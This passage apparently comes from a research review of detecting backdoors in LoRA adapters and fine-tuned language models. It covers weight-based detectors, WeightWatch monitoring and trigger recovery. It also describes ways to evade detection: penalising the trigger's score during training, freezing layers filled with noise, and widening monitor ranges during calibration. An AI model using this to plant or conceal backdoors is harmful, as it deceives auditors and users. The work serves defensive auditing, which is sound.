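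Lelle also tested a detector that runs the model. It puts various prefixes in front of known attacks and checks whether any prefix makes the classifier accept them unusually often. With thresholds set on the 1.5B model, it correctly classified every adapter in smaller tests on the other two models. But when none of the prefixes mentioned an RFC (a type of internet standards document), it missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters on the 1.5B model, depending on which statistic it used. The auditor also has to know which behaviour to test for.

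### What else the detectors could be measuring

The clean adapters in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were trained on data from eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics problems and code. The poisoned adapters had triggers in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. The paper does not report the poisoned adapters' ordinary training data, number of training steps or learning rate. If any of these differed systematically between the clean and poisoned adapters, logistic regression could tell the two groups apart without detecting the backdoor.

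Other experiments show that this concern is realistic. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a weight-based detector on six clean models, and it wrongly flagged two that had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every update to a typical size removed these false alarms without missing any backdoors. In Lelle's study, the threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can usually read the rank from the adapter file, but may not know the learning rate.

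Paul (2026) reports a more extreme case in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. A classifier separated adapters trained with direct preference optimisation on reversed preferences from healthy ones trained with supervised fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 100%. But the two groups differed in both training method and data. When Paul tested the classifier on harmful adapters made by a third method, which writes a direction straight into the weights, its AUROC was 0%. It ranked all of them as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences.

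Lelle's comparison is better controlled, because the clean and poisoned adapters share a task, a dataset and training settings. But the score may not measure the backdoor itself, since adapters with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples all scored above the clean range without having a working backdoor. The contradictory labels alone might raise the score. Lelle's comparison did not include adapters trained on a few mislabelled attacks without a trigger, which would test this. Detecting a failed attack could still help an auditor who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data.

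The two teams also disagree about what a backdoor does to an update. The first version of the five-statistic detector gave the most weight to kurtosis and concentration. Lelle found that measures of concentration performed close to chance and that detection depended on the size of the updates instead. Differences in tasks and triggers may explain the disagreement, but it suggests that no single signature of a backdoor holds across training setups.

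### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 adapters are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 95 of the 100 poisoned adapters and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so a flag is right in

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

of cases. For a flag to be right more often than not, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1%.

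The published tests are too small to establish such a low rate. The first version of the five-statistic detector wrongly flagged one of 50 clean adapters and caught 48 of 50 poisoned ones. At those rates, a flag would be right about a third of the time. Lelle's perfect result on the 1.5B model comes from a test with only four clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of those four.

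If a second detector with the same 95% and 5% rates made its errors independently of the first, an adapter flagged by both would have a 78% chance of being poisoned. But if both detectors react to an unusual learning rate, for example, the second flag adds little. An auditor should therefore follow up with a different kind of evidence, preferably a trigger shown to change the model's behaviour.

### Catching the trigger in use

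Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular value decomposition to monitor a model while people use it. Their method, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. In each layer, take the updates to the two matrices that write the results of attention and of the MLP into the model's activations.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each update.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
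4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as more conversations widen the ranges. The nth conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation often sets records in several directions.

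In the revised paper, WeightWatch flagged between 67% and 100% of triggered completions across nine combinations of training method and trigger type, and at least 93% in all but one. An earlier version reported 44% to 100% across 13 models, with false positives below 1.2%. Zhong and Raghunathan then replaced some of their test models because a poor dataset had made them incoherent, and detection improved.

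They suspect that the 67% case did badly because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, which had already widened the ranges. Repeating the test with made-up words such as "BADMAGIC" raised the share of flagged prompts from 27% to 53%, but the share of flagged completions rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words cannot be the whole explanation.

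WeightWatch detects a backdoor when someone uses the trigger. An auditor who examines an adapter before release, using conversations that never contain the trigger, will find nothing. If the calibration conversations contain the trigger, the auditor has to notice it during calibration, because it may widen the range treated as normal enough for later uses to go undetected. The method is better suited to a company that runs the model and can block suspicious requests than to an auditor who has to approve the model before release.

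### Naming the behaviour

To describe a backdoor's behaviour, an auditor can convert an update's strongest output direction into a ranked list of tokens. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for adapters with the "HACKED" backdoor and recorded the position of the first token related to "HACK". If no related token was among the top 20, they recorded the position as 21.

| Share of poisoned examples | Average position |
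|---|---|
| 0% | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

At 5%, an auditor reading the list would often see the word. At 1%, the word was usually absent, even though the detector could still flag such adapters. This was also an easy case, because the backdoor always produced the same word, whereas complying with harmful requests involves different words each time.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests singular value decomposition on AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours. It reports strong results on models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, but almost no improvement over the baseline on models trained on conversations that demonstrate it. Poisoned examples usually resemble the conversations, since they also demonstrate the behaviour.

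### Naming the trigger

Goel and colleagues trained weight readers that could not identify trigger codes, and Khilar cites a trained weight reader that recovered none of 100 triggers. *LoRAcles* reports the first non-trivial success at describing semantic triggers, which depend on the input's meaning rather than an exact string. An auditor would still have to test any trigger that a weight reader outputs.

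A trigger should leave a trace, because training repeats it many times in different contexts. *TokenScanner* (2026), which deals with adapters for image generators, approximates the update from n poisoned examples as

ΔW ≈ −η Σᵢ δᵢ (h + εᵢ)ᵀ,

where h is the part of the trigger's representation that stays the same, εᵢ is the part that varies with the context, and δᵢ is the error signal. The common part adds up, while the varying parts largely cancel out. In the running example, the model processes each of the 80 poisoned examples three times. If h and every εᵢ had length 1, the error signals were all equal and the contexts varied randomly, the common part would add up to 240 and the varying part to only about 27.

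Khilar uses this kind of trace to find a token of the trigger without ever running the suspect model:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary and record the vector x that each early layer receives for it. Average over five neutral openings, such as "In the year".
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base from those of the suspect model, and compute ‖ΔWx‖ for each token. This measures how differently the two models' layers respond to the token.
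3. Repeat the calculation for pairs of clean fine-tunes to find each token's normal mean and standard deviation, and count how many standard deviations above the mean the suspect's value lies.
4. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and report the highest-scoring token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

The comparison with clean models is essential because words differ in their usual scores and in how much those scores vary. Suppose "the" scores 20, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2 in clean models, while "ledger" scores 5, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. "The" has the higher raw score but is only 0.5 standard deviations above its mean, while "ledger" is 10 above. Khilar tried the method with and without this comparison in three cases, and it found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

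Khilar fine-tuned small models to agree with users' wrong answers when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers. Khilar finalized the method for finding triggers before creating the last set of test triggers. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

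An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the training loss, the method failed on both triggers tested, but the backdoor still worked every time. Another successful attack froze the first 13 layers during training and filled them with random noise. Cryptographers have shown that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test would detect, at least for some kinds of network. Khilar notes that those proofs do not cover an attacker who can only add poisoned data to an ordinary fine-tune.

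An auditor may not need the attacker's exact trigger phrase to demonstrate a backdoor, because many other strings may also activate it. After training on "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", Lelle's Qwen 1.5B model also accepted attacks that mentioned other RFCs. Llama 3.2 1B instead learned to respond to the opening "per". On the two adapters where training had worked well, the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated its backdoor in 85 to 90% of cases.

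### Harmful data without a trigger

A model trained on harmful data without a trigger may misbehave in ordinary use, so an auditor can test it directly. Paul trained adapters on 200 preference pairs with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to prefer the more harmful answer. On average, these adapters complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful instructions, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters. An auditor could find this difference without analysing the weights.

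The weights also contained information about the type of data. A classifier perfectly separated adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences from those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences, although the test set had only five adapters. Both groups were trained the same way, which makes this result more convincing than the comparison with healthy adapters. But all the preferences in these datasets were reversed. Paul varied the number of training steps from 50 to 2,000 but did not vary the share of harmful data, so the experiment does not show how small a share the classifier could detect.

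Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis of OLMo 7B, an open model with public fine-tuning data, suggests that a topic's share of the data is a poor guide to whether an auditor will find it. They had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each singular direction. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the sampled fine-tuning data but appeared in the summaries of three directions, while political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% and appeared in none. They suggest that some data may not change the model's behaviour much.

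The ADL study mixed harmful advice with ordinary chat, which comes closer to testing the effect of the harmful share. The mixing weakened the activation traces more than the behaviour. When the harmful share is small, questioning the model directly may therefore be more sensitive than looking for traces, provided that no trigger hides the behaviour.

### The running example's 80 poisoned examples

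| Task | Closest test | Result | Main difference from the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the adapter | Lelle, on Qwen 2.5 7B at rank 16 | AUROC 64.5% | Only about 550 to 600 training examples |
| Flag the adapter | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, with 1 to 5% poison | 100% accuracy | Smaller base model, possible differences in training |
| Name the behaviour | The "HACKED" adapters with 1% poison | Usually unreadable | One fixed word as the response |
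| Name the trigger | Khilar, on models with about 360 million weights | 14 of 14 | Full fine-tuning, 12.5% poison |
| Recover the examples | Membership inference on Llama 2 7B with LoRA | 4.3% of training texts at 0.1% false positives | Requires a pool that contains the examples |

The backdoor is probably easy to install. Lelle needed only 15 poisoned examples on the 7B model to make a backdoor work in 96% of cases, although that backdoor produced a one-word label, which is easier to teach than compliance with harmful requests. Results from the two detectors conflict on whether an auditor could flag the adapter. The auditor could find out which result applies by training clean and poisoned adapters on similar data, with several seeds and learning rates, and checking whether either detector separates them.

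Auditors can guess a backdoor's behaviour more easily than they can read it from the weights. Bypassing refusals is an obvious purpose for a backdoor, so an auditor can look for it without evidence from the adapter, but testing the guess requires the trigger or something close to it.

Khilar's method could in principle suggest a candidate trigger, because an auditor can compute ‖BAx‖ for an adapter as easily as ‖ΔWx‖ for a full fine-tune. The signal would probably be much weaker than in Khilar's models, which processed the trigger about 1,500 times during training, compared with 240 times here, and the random starting values in A would add noise. The auditor would also need several clean adapters for the same base model. Reporting the top ten or twenty tokens would make the list more likely to include the trigger, and the auditor could test each token by putting it in front of harmful requests.

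Finding the trigger would not recover the 80 examples. The auditor could collect the model's triggered answers, but these would show what the examples trained the model to do, not their exact wording. A trigger would help much more if the examples came from a public source, because the auditor could search that source for it. Searching a large collection of documents for a rare phrase produces hardly any false alarms, unlike a membership test.
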